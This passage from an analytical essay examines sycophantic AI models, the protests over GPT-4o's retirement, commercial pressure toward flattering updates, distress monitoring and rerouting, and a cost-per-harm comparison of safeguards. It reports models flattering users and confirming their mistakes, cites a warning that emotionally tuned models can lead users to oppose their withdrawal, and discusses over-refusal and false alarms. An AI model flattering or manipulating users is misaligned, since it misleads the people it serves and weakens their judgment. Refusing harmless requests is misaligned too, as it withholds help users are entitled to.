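*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One person who ran a creative business had treated the model as a partner and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Many users also resented having no say in the decision.

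The protest lasted for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% the style or quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement.

These people were a small minority. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts and Lai's from 381, and people who post under a protest hashtag are likely to feel more strongly than most. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be 800,000 people out of 800 million users. That figure understates how many people missed GPT-4o, because most users weren't paying and so couldn't choose it.

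A population-wide change can therefore do almost no harm to most people and a great deal to a few, some of whom may be the users it was meant to protect. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Some protesters may have been influenced in this way, but that is a poor reason to dismiss them all. The business owner had lost a working tool, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides flattering people less.

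### Commercial pressure

A company that makes its assistant franker may also lose customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated this pressure for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat how often people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success. Users who tried that month's flattering update to GPT-4o, known internally as HH, were more likely to return daily. OpenAI released the update over the objections of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

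When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described the last couple of updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Removing the sycophancy quickly would have meant giving up improvements that users wanted.

The pressure returned after GPT-5 came out. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it aims for healthy engagement and that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful.

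That is partly true, since people do return to useful products. The memo doesn't show that OpenAI made any model more sycophantic to meet the goal. But the memo weakens the argument that flat subscriptions protect users by making heavy use unprofitable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company that had to justify a very high valuation to investors, and a growing number of daily users helps to do that even if some of them cost more than they pay.

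Companies have a commercial reason to prefer the high-risk strategy, whatever its merits, because a franker default may put off many customers, while most people never see a crisis banner. OpenAI has let users choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT. This reduces complaints about a franker default, but it also lets the people most drawn to flattery turn some of it back on.

### Monitoring everyone to find a few

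In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company now also looks for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic also runs a classifier on Claude.ai conversations. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a company has to scan the messages of about 670 people for each one who does.

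Most people would probably mind a program scanning their messages less than a stranger reading them. But the scan creates a record that a named customer may be suicidal or delusional. That record could leak, or a court could demand it, and it would be damaging even if it were wrong. Akpinar and colleagues reduce the intrusion by judging only the assistant's replies, but those replies often repeat what the user has confided.

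#### Complaints about rerouting

The high-risk measure most visible to users has been OpenAI's switching of sensitive conversations to another model. People who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o found a different model answering them. Responding to complaints in September 2025, Turley said that the system decides for each message whether to switch models, that each switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask (quoted in Willison, 2025).

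A user who didn't think to ask might therefore not know why the replies had changed. Of the posts that could be interpreted, Wu classed 7.9% as mainly about rerouting, safety mechanisms and similar interventions. Many of these posts described a more rigid model or a worse experience. They don't show how often the system had misjudged the writers, who might have disliked a correct decision just as much.

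#### False alarms and stigma

If a company locks someone's account by mistake, that person may lose months of work. Even a false alarm with no practical consequences can hurt, because the assistant has treated a healthy person as unwell. A mild version of this irritated some GPT-5.2 Instant users enough that they complained, and it may be much worse for someone who has had to fight to be taken seriously after a psychiatric diagnosis.

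Some kinds of error can be kept rare. In Anthropic's tests of single messages, Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests about subjects such as suicide prevention research. But a model can also mishandle such a request by answering it while talking to a researcher as if they were a patient.

#### Hiding distress

People may also learn to avoid the detector. A teenager who knows that mentioning self-harm could alert a parent may stop mentioning it, or say a friend is going through it. The early hepatitis B programme had a similar weakness among people who injected drugs.

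Akpinar and colleagues note that blunt measures can also push users towards less restrictive services. If the people in most danger are the most likely to hide their distress or leave, the detector's recall will fall after launch, and the company may mistake the drop in flags for a drop in distress. It is unclear how many people would do this. A mild response, such as a more careful reply, gives them less reason to hide or leave.

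### Cost per harm prevented

To compare the strategies, a company can divide everything a measure costs, including the burden on users, by the number of harms it prevents. For a population-wide change:

**cost per harm prevented = (development cost + users × annoyance per user) ÷ (all harms × share prevented)**

For a high-risk measure:

**cost per harm prevented = (development cost + users × monitoring cost per user + people flagged × burden per flagged person) ÷ (harms in the high-risk group × recall × effectiveness)**

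In the earlier example, an assistant has 1,000,000 users, 10,000 of whom have a 2% risk of serious harm in a year. The population-wide cut prevents 139 cases and the targeted measure prevents 80. Suppose that the detector flags half of the high-risk group and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, for a total of 24,800 people. Suppose also that each measure costs $200,000 to develop and that monitoring costs 20 cents per user. The table gives two invented cases.

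| | Irritating default, mild response to flags | Barely noticeable default, harsh response to flags |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance per user | $2 | $0.20 |
| Burden per flagged person | $20 | $100 |
| Total cost, population-wide | $2.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Total cost, high-risk | $0.9 million | $2.9 million |
| Cost per harm prevented, population-wide | $15,800 | $2,900 |
| Cost per harm prevented, high-risk | $11,200 | $36,000 |

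In the first case, the burden on a flagged person is ten times the annoyance to an ordinary user, but the population-wide change still imposes more burden per harm prevented because it affects about 40 times as many people. In the second case, the population-wide change is so slight that its total burden is small even across a million users, while the harsh response to flagged people makes the burden of the high-risk measure very large. Four-fifths of the people flagged were not in the high-risk group, so most of that burden falls on people with little to gain.

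The ranking of the two strategies would not change in either case if each person in the high-risk group had a 10% risk. In the first case, it would reverse if the annoyance cost less than about $1.36 per user. A developer might therefore achieve more by making a frank assistant more pleasant than by improving the detector.

Annoyance is hard to value in money, although a company could learn something from how many people cancel or switch after a change. The net cost to users could even be negative, because an assistant that stops confirming mistakes saves people from bad decisions. If users gain more from this than they lose in pleasantness, the change is worth making even without counting the serious harms it prevents. The strategy that costs less per harm prevented may also prevent fewer harms in total, as the high-risk measure does in the first case.

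### The ethical dispute

#### May a company change everyone's service to protect a minority?

One objection is that adults should decide for themselves what sort of assistant they want. A protester quoted by Lai compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches a plate from a child. OpenAI's staff had argued over this in 2020, when users of Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology, were becoming attached to their chatbots. Some employees thought the app was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it promised to expand users' choice on the principle of "treating adults like adults".

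The first argument for changing the default is that somebody has to choose one. OpenAI's users asked for neither the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 nor its replacement. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The default can also affect people who don't use the assistant. If it persuades someone that a quarrel was entirely their partner's fault, the partner may suffer for it.

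The size of the vulnerable minority also matters. Altman attributed the serious problems to a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Most of these people will never come to serious harm, but a safeguard is easier to justify to the users who don't need it if it helps one user in ten rather than one in a thousand.

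The objection is strongest when a company removes humour or friendliness, which many people reasonably enjoy. It is much weaker when the company removes false praise, because few people want an assistant to mislead them, even if they enjoy the praise at the time. But developers can't yet fully separate friendliness from false praise, as the warmth experiment showed.

#### May a company infer a user's mental health?

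A company that can see someone planning suicide and does nothing is hard to defend. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Looking for the people in greatest danger is also fairer, because a company that refuses to do so leaves them with whatever protection suits the average user.

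The opposing argument is that someone who asks for help with an email hasn't agreed to a psychiatric assessment. The company isn't their doctor, can't examine them, and has commercial reasons to learn about them. A patient can usually ask a doctor to explain or correct a diagnosis, whereas a user may never find out that the assistant has begun treating them as unstable.

Much of this dispute depends on what the company infers about users. An assistant can reply carefully to a message about wanting to die without deciding whether the writer has depression. Concluding from months of conversations that someone is becoming psychotic is much more serious, and keeping that conclusion on file is even more so. Asking people in advance, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact, answers the objection about consent for those who sign up.
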